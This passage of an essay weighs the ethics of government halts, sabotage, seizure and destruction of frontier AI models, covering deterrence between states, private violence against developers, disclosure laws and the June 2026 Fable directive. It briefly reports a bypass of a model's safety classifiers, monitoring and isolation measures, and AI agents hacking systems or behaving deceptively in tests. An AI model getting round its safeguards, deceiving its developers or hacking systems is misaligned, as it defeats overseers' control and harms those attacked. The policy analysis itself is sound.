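In 1952, President Harry Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Five years earlier, Congress had considered giving the government such a power and had chosen not to. That refusal matters morally as well as legally, because an official who uses a power that lawmakers have debated and refused is overriding their decision, which would not be the case if they had never voted on it.

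AI differs from a sudden fire because experts have warned about it for years, so a state without a law is partly to blame for its own emergency. But the people at risk are not to blame, and a president who had not blocked the law himself could treat the legislature's failure as part of his circumstances, much as Enoch's bystander treats the lifeguard who stays in her chair.

The legal scholar Oren Gross suggested in 2003 that officials who break the law in an emergency should admit it openly and ask the public to approve it afterwards. If the public refuses, they may have to resign, pay damages or face trial. This gives officials a reason to break the law only when they expect the public to approve after seeing the evidence.

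On this approach, the president could probably halt the escaping model for 30 days, and the order would then lapse unless lawmakers confirmed it. The company would lose about $800 million over those 30 days, based on the example run's costs. Halting the example run for a full year by decree would be much harder to defend, because nothing in the example suggests the model could hurt anyone before lawmakers had time to vote. Anthropic's request for a statutory process, after the June 2026 order restricting its models, rests on similar reasoning.

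### Sabotage between rival states

The United States and China have no common judge above them, so they are closer to Locke's people without a government. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares their position to the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction, and calls the AI version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, rivals will sabotage a state's aggressive bid for AI dominance before it succeeds, and a state that expects this will be less likely to try.

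MAIM is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence. As Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on disrupting a project that has not yet hurt anyone. This difference makes MAIM much harder to justify than nuclear deterrence.

The theory is partly a prediction about what states will do. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks it into three claims, taking the United States as the leader for simplicity. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone built superintelligence. It would then interfere enough to delay the American project by at least six months. And America would back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives these claims probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming the ones before it, so the chance that all three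 hold is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is more skeptical, calling it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless.

Even if it were certain that one state would attack another, it would not follow that the attack was permissible. A detective can be sure that one gang will attack another without thinking the attack permissible. Delaney separates the prediction from the recommendation that governments should try to make MAIM more stable. He thinks that whether they should depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make AI safe without a long pause, and how good a future shared with China would be. Someone could agree with him about all of these and still deny that one state may attack another to bring about the better outcome.

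Writers on just war usually distinguish pre-emptive attacks, on an enemy that is about to strike, from preventive attacks, on a rival that may become dangerous later. Most accept some pre-emptive attacks and reject nearly all preventive ones. Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* that a state may strike first if its enemy clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. He thinks Israel met these conditions when it attacked Egypt in 1967, but that European states did not when they went to war in the eighteenth century just to keep a neighbour from growing too strong.

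A foreign training run usually fails the test of intent. A company that hopes to sell medicines does not intend to injure anybody, and people can use a powerful model for many things besides conquest. The danger of waiting is a stronger argument for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that once AI systems do AI research without human help, a small lead could become overwhelming within months or years.

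But intent matters much less if the fear is that nobody will control the model. A foreign developer may wish everyone well, but if its training run carries a 1% chance of killing them, people abroad have the same complaint as its compatriots and even less say. This is a better ground for sabotage than the balance of power, but a state cannot appeal to it while continuing an equally dangerous run of its own. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* considers war unlikely, but finds that a preventive attack would be more likely to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent one. If that is right, self-defence could not justify most of the attacks to be expected.

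Proportionality is also a much greater obstacle between nuclear powers than at home. If a foreign government's sabotage of the example run reduced the risk by as much as a year's halt would, it would save 40 million lives on average. A 2% chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill 2 billion people would cancel out that benefit. On the Forecasting Research Institute panel's estimate for rapid progress, stopping one run saves only 80,000 lives on average, so a one-in-25,000 chance of such a war would cancel it out. Interference that ruined a training run and hurt nobody would resemble a halt if the rival did not respond with force, but an attack that killed engineers or guards would not, because they are civilians.

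A preventive attack may not work, either. In 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that Iraq had no dedicated weapons programme before the attack and began a secret one after it.

### Whether sabotage is self-defence

Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, who object that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. In their view, the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, and rivals who threaten its project are only trying to preserve some balance of power.

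Both sides are partly right. Threatening to wreck a project is coercive, but that alone does not make it wrong. The more serious objection is that the threat is unilateral. The threatening state decides for itself what its rival intends, how close the rival is to succeeding and what response is fair, so Locke's worry about people who judge their own cases applies in full.

The evidence is also likely to be poor. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats a criticism he made with two RAND colleagues. He doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and a misunderstanding could set off a conflict. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises the same problem.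 Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, with or without their proposals. That may be true, but it doesn't excuse a state that attacks on bad evidence.

They want states to discuss their limits in advance, to respond in small steps and to treat fully automated AI research as the clearest warning sign. This would give a rival fair notice, as a published law does for a company. But they also defend keeping some threats vague, since uncertainty can deter too. It's difficult to do both, because a state that doesn't know which act will bring an attack can't reliably avoid one.

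Necessity requires states to try milder measures first. Mazarr proposes that America and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and rely on resilience for protection. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a leading state might avert a preventive war just by making its adversaries more confident that it would not trample their interests. Delaney warns that there might be nothing to hold the leader to such promises once it had overwhelming power. Even so, a state that has never asked for assurances can hardly call an attack its last resort, and a leader that refuses to give them makes its rivals' fears more reasonable.

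Force would have a better claim to authority under a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out when members could act against a state that was developing superintelligence. They could use limited military force only after all diplomacy had failed, and would have to stop once the threat was gone. These rules would be public, and members could not complain that they had never accepted them. Because a country outside the treaty would not have accepted them, members would have to justify force against it by the danger to their own people, and they would still judge that danger themselves.

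### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors allege that a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco before dawn on 10 April 2026, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt and that, according to the federal complaint, the man had written about "our impending extinction". The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) says he travelled to the city to kill the head of the company. State prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, and he pleaded not guilty. In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set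 a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, condemned the attack. He says the suspect had posted 34 messages in the group's public chat server, none of them an explicit call to violence, but had no formal role in the group. Mowshowitz thinks AI may well kill everyone, and he says nearly all the prominent people who share this fear have condemned private violence for years. He also wants the few campaigners who call developers murderers to stop.

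### Why extreme danger does not license private violence

People may use force to defend themselves and others without permission when an attack is under way or imminent and the police cannot come in time. This does not cover someone who expects AI to kill everyone, because a training run that lasts for months leaves time to vote, lobby, sue, publish and alert the authorities. Killing an executive also can't be necessary to remove the danger, because it would not remove it. The company would appoint a successor, and both the company and its rivals would keep running their chips.

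The attacker would also be deciding for everyone else. Billions of people have a stake in what happens to AI, including patients waiting for new medicines. They did not choose him, and they cannot inspect his evidence, appeal against his decision or vote him out. People make a very similar complaint about developers, that they gamble with everyone's lives without asking.

Violence would probably also make a halt less likely. It would win sympathy for the targeted company, let opponents treat peaceful critics as accomplices and give governments a reason to move AI development out of public view. Soares, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that "high stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Among the campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied, 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Those campaigns aimed to overthrow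 governments or expel occupiers, so the figures apply only loosely to a movement that wants a law.

Private judgment is unreliable for a further reason, which would hold even if everyone involved were calm and well informed. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described it in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose ten people can each take some drastic action alone, and the action would in fact be a mistake. Each studies the evidence carefully and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that it is needed. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

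1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

With 100 people, it is almost certain that somebody will act mistakenly. To keep the chance below 5% with only ten, each could be wrong at most about once in 200 times. The person who acts will tend to be the one with the most extreme estimate, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. The chance that somebody acts mistakenly is lower when people share the same evidence, because their errors are not independent, but far more than ten people are worried about AI.

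Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position discuss what they know and give weight to the group's judgment instead of acting alone. If nearly everybody who shares a person's fears thinks violence is wrong, that is strong evidence that he has made a mistake in favoring it. The unilateralist's curse applies to developers as well. If ten companies can each build a dangerous model, one is likely to be built if even a single company wrongly thinks its model is safe. The curse is therefore as good an argument for common rules about AI as it is against vigilantes.

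### A rule without exceptions

Mowshowitz rejects all political violence, however high the stakes. Even people who think that enough lives can override a constraint have a reason to accept this, because a rule that permits violence "when the danger is extreme" leaves each person to decide when that is. Mowshowitz reports that some supporters of faster AI have called for violence against its critics, on the theory that delaying AI lets sick people die. They could cite 62 million deaths a year. If private conviction justified violence, it would justify theirs too, and both sides would live in fear.

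The rule against political violence applies to people who can still oppose a policy lawfully, so it is consistent with admiring the German officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944, as many people do. Those officers lived under a dictatorship that was murdering millions, and no election or court could stop it. The rule allows no exceptions for people who have lawful means, because its purpose is to keep them from relying on their own judgment about when violence is justified.

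Critics often say that this restraint is only tactical. In the messages Mowshowitz collects, they argue that anyone who truly expected Altman to cause human extinction would want to stop him by force. They conclude that people who condemn violence either doubt their own warnings or object only because violence would not work.

Mowshowitz answers that it would be immoral even if it were effective, and that people talk about whether it works because hardly anyone disputes that it is wrong. Giving a practical reason does not cancel a moral one. A surgeon who says that killing one patient to give his organs to five others would destroy trust in hospitals has not admitted that she would do it if nobody could find out.

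The charge is stronger against someone who objects to violence only because of its consequences, since her objection would disappear if the consequences changed. But even she can have good reason to follow a rule strictly. A pilot goes through the whole checklist even when he feels sure the plane is fine, because feeling sure is a poor guide to whether it is. Her rule would differ from a tactic that changes when an opportunity comes along, because she would keep to it even when breaking it seemed likely to have better consequences.

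A person can consistently support government force against AI companies and condemn private attacks on them, much as most people want the police to arrest burglars but do not want their neighbours to shoot them. Some critics find this position inconsistent, but their objection is stronger against those who would let a single state bomb another country's data centres on its own judgment, since such a state has much less of the authority that distinguishes the police from private citizens.

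### Protest and refusal to work

Opponents of AI development who reject violence can still march outside a company's offices, publish criticism and ask lawmakers for a ban. These are all attempts to persuade. They may embarrass the company, but it remains free to ignore them.

Refusing to work is harder to classify. An engineer who says "stop this run or I will resign" is trying to change the company's decision by making one option worse for it, as a threat does. But once she has served her notice, the company has no claim to her labour, so she imposes no penalty by withdrawing it. Her position is like that of an employer who says "do your job or I will fire you". In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, though it could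 have hired other people and carried on.

An engineer who deletes the model as she leaves coerces the company by taking the decision away from it. An engineer who stays and secretly ruins the training run also coerces the company, and she deceives her colleagues as well. Protesters who block the entrance to a data centre use mild force. Rawls thought that breaking the law in protest could be justified in a nearly just society if the protesters acted openly and without violence, opposed a serious injustice, had already tried ordinary appeals without success, and accepted the legal penalty. Such protest is much less coercive than an attack, and a court can judge it afterwards.

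Refusal also largely avoids the unilateralist's curse. If one engineer in ten wrongly decides that a model is too dangerous to work on, the company loses a tenth of its engineers and the training run continues. The run stops only if most of the engineers reach the same conclusion.

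## Disclosure, halts and seizures judged case by case

A demand for documents takes up some of a developer's lawyers' time, while an order to destroy a model can erase years of work. A government may therefore have good reason to demand documents but not nearly enough to order a model destroyed. The questions for each measure are which rights it infringes, how much evidence officials need before using it, whether something milder would work about as well, whether the government could undo it after a mistake, and who can overrule the officials.

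### What a company may keep to itself

Trade secrecy is a much better objection to publishing a developer's test results than to requiring the developer to show them to a regulator in confidence. A developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars learning how to train a model well, and it loses that advantage if a competitor gets the details. Confidential disclosure need not give competitors those details. Drug companies tell regulators what is in a new medicine and how they make it, without telling each other. The objection is also stronger against letting an inspector take a job with a rival the month after seeing the results.

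The developer might also object that the government is forcing it to speak. In 1943 the US Supreme Court ruled that a state could not make schoolchildren salute the flag, because people have a right not to profess beliefs they do not hold. A company that has to report when its model broke out of a test is disclosing a fact rather than professing a belief, like a restaurant that has to tell health inspectors how many customers fell ill. The objection would be stronger if the law made the company declare its model unacceptably dangerous, so a disclosure law should require dates, logs and results and leave the conclusions to officials.

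Security is a more serious worry. Someone can use a report on how a model's safeguards failed to make them fail again, and an office that collects such reports from every developer would be an attractive target for spies. This is a reason to limit who reads what. For example, inspectors could study the most sensitive details on the company's premises and take away only their findings.

A government can demand disclosure on weaker evidence than it needs for a halt, partly because disclosure makes later decisions more accurate. Take the test described earlier, which catches 90% of deadly models and gives a false alarm for 5% of safe ones. Suppose developers have already used it, and the government would halt every run like the example run for a year if it couldn't see the results. If it could see them, it would need to halt only the 6% or so of runs that set off the alarm. It would still save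 about 36 million of the 40 million lives per run on average. The average cost to a developer would fall from $10 billion to about $585 million, and far fewer patients would have to wait for new medicines. A developer with a safe model would usually be better off if everyone had to disclose.

Disclosure is also cheap. If preparing the documents costs $10 million, the earlier test requires a benefit 1,000 times as large, or $10 billion. At $10 million a life, the demand for disclosure must save 1,000 lives on average, so it must cut the risk of extinction by one in 8 million, compared with one in 8,000 for the halt.

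This argument has a limit, because officials might learn something from almost any document. Before demanding documents, they should be able to name the decision that depends on them.

### A reporting law and two subpoenas

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already requires some disclosure. As Perez describes it, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The public records law does not cover the reports, but the state publishes an anonymised summary each year. A developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty.

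SB 53 infringes developers' rights only slightly, because they know the rule in advance, it applies to all of them, and their secrets stay reasonably safe. Its main weakness is that it doesn't tell officials what to do with the reports they receive or ensure that they have the expertise and authority to intervene. Perez finds the same gap in a similar New York law that takes effect in January 2027. The gap weakens the moral case for these laws as well as the practical one, since officials who can't act on a report can't justify requiring it on the grounds that it will improve their decisions.

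The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, investigated particular companies instead. On 14 October 2026 it sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An unnamed source told Curi that the agency also planned to make top executives testify. A spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking into potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

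The FTC had plenty of evidence to justify asking questions, because several unreleased models had broken into websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Subpoenas are also subject to fairly good review, since a company can ask the commission to narrow one and the commission has to go to court to enforce it. But ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) notes that Meta had disclosed an autonomous hack too. Unless the commission has a reason to treat Meta differently, it should ask Meta the same questions.

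A bigger problem is that the FTC collects this evidence partly so that it can sue. A developer that tested its models thoroughly and wrote down every failure has more to hand over than one that never tested them, and its lawyers may advise it to test less thoroughly next time. American aviation partly solves this problem by letting pilots report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA. The aviation regulator normally does not punish them for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A similar rule for AI could protect developers that report incidents honestly and still let the government punish those that hide them.

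Consumer law also fits some of these questions better than others. If Anthropic or OpenAI told customers that its safeguards were stronger than they were, the FTC is the right body to investigate. But customers haven't been misled about a model they have never used, however dangerous it may be, so officials who want information about catastrophic risk should ask for a law written for that purpose.

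### The directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a model that was better than almost any human expert at finding and exploiting software flaws. The public got Claude Fable 5, which used smaller AI systems called classifiers to block requests that looked like hacking. A small group of trusted organisations got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards so that they could find and repair flaws. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected.

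Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had also threatened Anthropic with export controls a few weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to an earlier Mythos model. Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

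Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. It faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

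Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports the government's case as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said a credible partner had shown that people could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it as a cyber weapon. He said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, Anthropic had refused, and export controls were a reluctant last resort.

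Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) rejected almost all of this. The company had seen evidence only of a narrow bypass, which had turned up a few minor, known flaws. Other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. No tester had found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic suspected that no developer could make a model impossible to bypass, so applying the government's standard across the industry would stop nearly every new release.

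The dispute ended with a technical fix. Anthropic trained a classifier that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public got Fable back the next day.

### Whether the June halt was justified

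A short halt was defensible on the evidence officials had that Friday. Amazon knew the model well and had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Officials could not tell in an afternoon whether the bypass was trivial. If it was serious, attackers could have done a great deal of damage over a weekend.

But the halt lasted 18 days, and a good reason for the first three does not justify the other 15. The main factual question was whether other models could do what Fable had done, and engineers could have checked that quickly. When Anthropic ran the comparison, several weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Anthropic had an interest in this result, so officials were right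 not to take its word, but they could have repeated the tests themselves.

The comparison also weakens the government's reasoning. An official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not reach Mythos's level. If what Fable did for Amazon's researchers was dangerous, the government should have halted every model that could do the same, and if it was harmless, the bypass was a poor reason to halt Fable. Officials could answer that one gap in the safeguards suggested worse ones that nobody had found. That fear is reasonable, but it supports a few days of intensive testing better than an order with no end date.

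The bypass was an even weaker reason to withdraw Mythos 5, because its users were already meant to have abilities that Fable's safeguards blocked. If the government distrusted some of those users, it could have removed them from the list. Anthropic had already cut off one global telecoms company at the government's request. Instead, organisations that were using Mythos to repair their software lost access for at least two weeks.

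Nationality was also a poor test of danger. The order barred a Canadian engineer at Anthropic from working on the safeguards, but it would have let an American criminal keep using Fable if the company had been able to tell American users from foreign ones.

No independent body checked any of this before the models went offline, and the government published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security noted at the time. Bloomberg later obtained the letter. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick had relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from a few countries to restrict every foreign national. It is also doubtful that answering someone's question over the internet counts as exporting the model. This is a moral problem as well as a legal one, because Anthropic did not have fair notice. It could have read the export rules carefully before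 the release and still not learned that it needed a licence.

The motive for a halt matters too, because it affects when the halt will end. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, if Anthropic could not make its models bypass-proof, the solution might be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". If a halt lasts until officials feel respected, rather than until a fault is repaired, the company cannot know when it will be allowed to resume.

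After the halt, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the government might switch its models off again. The measures may all be good ideas, but promises made in that position are only partly voluntary.

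Zvi Mowshowitz condemns all this in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, saying the supposed bypass was only a request to "fix this code". But he still thinks the White House must be able to order a model offline for a good reason and deserves some deference in an emergency. He also thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down.

### What OpenAI's pause cost

Two months later, OpenAI stopped some of its own work without being ordered to. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Forlini notes in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that the company's policy required a pause at that level. It was the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety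 reasons.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial pause. For two weeks, the company stopped training its newest models meant for release with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after that. Smaller runs and tests continued, and customers kept their products. Meanwhile engineers cut risky work off from the internet and built a new monitoring system. If the system raises an alarm and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

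OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but published no total. The monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing power as whatever it monitors. At the example run's rate of $10 billion a year, a two-week pause would cost about $380 million.

Monitoring and isolation are milder than a halt, so the requirement of necessity gives a government reason to try them first. Suppose they would cost the company in the example run $1 billion, a tenth of what the halt would cost, and remove 0.25 percentage points of risk, half as much as the halt. They would save 20 million lives on average. The halt would save 20 million more, so they would not work "about as well" and do not make it unnecessary. But if a government requires these measures first, the halt is worth imposing only for whatever further risk it removes.

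A halt may add little if the company waits for it to end. OpenAI's two weeks were useful because engineers spent them strengthening the safeguards. A government that orders a halt should therefore state what work it expects in the meantime and let the company's safety researchers keep using the model. For much the same reason, OpenAI moved safety work to its new, more secure systems before other research.

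OpenAI's pause does not show that governments can leave such decisions to developers, because outsiders cannot count on developers to stop voluntarily. The company chose when to stop, what to exempt and when to resume, and Forlini points out that outsiders did not know enough about the July attack to judge whether the new safeguards were adequate. Anthropic had once committed to pausing if its models became too capable for it to control, but dropped the commitment in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Perez adds that Anthropic undid part of one model's training that month and froze some training environments in April, but told the public about neither until August.

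### Who may order a halt, and on what evidence

In most places no official could have forced OpenAI to stop. Perez surveyed forty governance instruments and found seven with binding stopping requirements: the EU's AI Act, a California law on labelling AI-generated content, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and one Vietnamese law. Only the EU's law, Vietnam's and one of Korea's provide for stopping a system while it is running. California's applies when a business changes a system so that it can no longer label its output, which has little to do with danger.

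Even these laws divide authority strangely. The EU requires high-risk systems to have a stop button, but no public authority may press it. The European Commission can make a company withdraw a general-purpose model from the market and, if the company refuses, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown, so it is unclear who should act first.

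The laws are weaker still on evidence. Many let the company judge whether its own system has become dangerous enough to stop, the same problem that worried Locke about people judging their own cases. Perez finds only two triggers that depend on risk and not on the company's judgment. Korea's is imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Vietnam's is a temporary rule for older systems that the authorities consider likely to cause serious harm.

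None of the seven specifies who may let a system resume, or on what evidence. This gap matters morally because anyone could start a halt and officials, with no duty to end it, could prolong it for as long as they liked. The June directive was better in this one respect, since the government tested a repair and then restored access in stages, but the two sides had to improvise the procedure while the models were offline.

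Perez also examined 1,213 incidents in which AI did some harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. In 632 cases somebody could have stopped it but did not, and legal authority was missing in 506 of those. Where the harm was physical or the system was an agent, the technical means were more often missing. Language models sorted the incidents, and the result depends heavily on how deepfakes are classified, so it is a poor guide to training runs. But it suggests that officials will often face a harmful system without clear power to stop it, and may then stretch another law, as Lutnick did.

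In June, Anthropic asked Congress to require safety tests for the largest models and to let the government block or delay releases that posed catastrophic risks, Quartz reports. By October it was circulating a draft bill, which Politico published. The draft set a stricter standard for blocking a model, requiring the government to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

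The draft would almost certainly have prevented the June halt, because a bypass that reveals minor, known flaws is not an imminent catastrophe. But it might also prevent justified halts, unless courts treated a risk as imminent whenever waiting would remove the chance to prevent the harm.

The standard is also ambiguous about what the government has to prove. If it must show that a catastrophe will probably happen, it can never stop a run with a 1% risk. If it must show only that the run carries a 1% risk of killing everyone, good evidence for that figure might be enough. The second reading is much closer to Mill's "definite risk of damage".

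Going to court first also takes time, and there may not be enough if a model is escaping. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to limit, suspend or shut down a system after certain incidents, without waiting for a court. The developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. A federal appeals court could review the order within 60 days. However, because the bill applies only after an incident, it would not help against a danger that arrives all at once. Perez also notes that it sets no time limit on the order.

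A law could combine the best parts of the two bills. Officials could order a halt of a few days on a credible warning, but each extension would require a judge's approval and stronger evidence. Perez recommends that every emergency order include its reasons and what the company must do to resume, and that it expire unless officials show again that it is necessary. Under such rules, the government could have taken Fable offline on 12 June, but would have had to explain the bypass to a judge the following week.

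### Stopping part of a system

How mild a halt can be depends partly on how easy it is, technically, to stop and resume the work. A training run is relatively easy to interrupt. One company usually controls the machines, and it saves copies of the unfinished model as it goes, so it can later continue from roughly the same place.

An agent already at work is much harder to stop. Perez lists six places to intervene: the model, the agent's connections to other services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies often control them. If the model's owner stops the model from answering, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. An agent that loses access to one tool may find another. Cutting the power can destroy records that investigators need, and it does not recall messages or payments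 already sent.

A stop can be partial, and the mildest measures work best against a narrow danger that people understand. Anthropic's new classifier blocked one technique and left the rest of Fable running. A developer can also suspend one customer, or cut a model off from the internet, as OpenAI did. Perez suggests delaying when some of an agent's actions become final, so that a person can cancel a bank transfer or restore a deleted file. These measures would do little against a model that is good at getting around controls and whose aims nobody understands, so a government may have to stop that whole system.

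Shutting down an entire AI system can hurt people once hospitals or water companies rely on it. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider this risk before a shutdown. The risk is a good reason to stop a dangerous model during training, when nobody depends on it yet.

Some engineers propose chips that work only while someone keeps renewing their licence. A regulator could then stop a training run without entering the building. But this raises the worry about turnkey totalitarianism again, because whoever renewed the licences could also stop any other work on those chips.

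### Pausing, destroying and punishing

Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence would go well beyond any of these measures. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban developing or deploying such systems and halt all "advanced" AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning they would cease to exist, and people could spend up to 20 years in prison.

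The pause, the destruction of systems and perhaps the closure of some companies could all prevent harm. Prison mainly punishes people who have already broken the law, although the threat of it may deter others. It therefore requires proof that the person being punished was to blame, which preventive measures do not.

As prevention, the pause has the advantage of covering every developer, so no company could complain that its rivals were still running. But it would stop runs that carry hardly any of the risk, and its length would depend on how quickly Congress and the agency worked. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it, and a new AI agency would still have to write its rules. Opponents could make the pause almost permanent by refusing to fund the agency. An expiry date would help, as long as Congress could vote to extend the pause. An exemption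 for smaller models would also help.

Destroying a model is harder to justify than halting it, because officials cannot restore it if they were wrong. Destroying it would also eliminate evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve a model after a shutdown so that investigators could learn what went wrong. Destruction may not work either, since nobody can yet prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

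The usual alternative is to keep the model offline under guard, but that carries a risk too. Suppose a model has set off the alarm in the earlier test, so that it has a 15% chance of being deadly, and that thieves have a 0.1% chance of stealing the stored copy and running it. Storing it would kill 0.15 × 0.001 × 8 billion, or 1.2 million, people on average. Suppose that destroying it would delay new medicines by six months if it was in fact safe, and that those medicines would prevent 1% of deaths. About 31 million people die in six months, so destroying the model would cost

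0.85 × 0.01 × 31 million ≈ 264,000 lives.

On these numbers, officials should destroy the model. If the storage were ten times as secure, keeping the model would lead to only 120,000 deaths on average, and they should keep it. So it would be a mistake to rule destruction out or to make it automatic, as a ban on every superintelligent system might. A court should first ask how dangerous the particular model is and how safely someone could store it.

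Seizure raises a further problem because the government might use the model for surveillance or war, whereas a halt stops everyone from using it. A law that permits seizure should forbid officials to run the model except in tests that an independent body has approved, just as police may not drive a dangerous car they have impounded.

Dissolving a company is hard to defend as prevention. If its managers cannot be trusted, a court could replace them or forbid the company to train large models, and the rest of the business could carry on. Most of the people who would lose their jobs or savings are not responsible for the danger. Mistakes are also difficult to repair. Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm with about 28,000 employees in the United States, collapsed after a criminal conviction in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then almost nothing was left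 of the firm.

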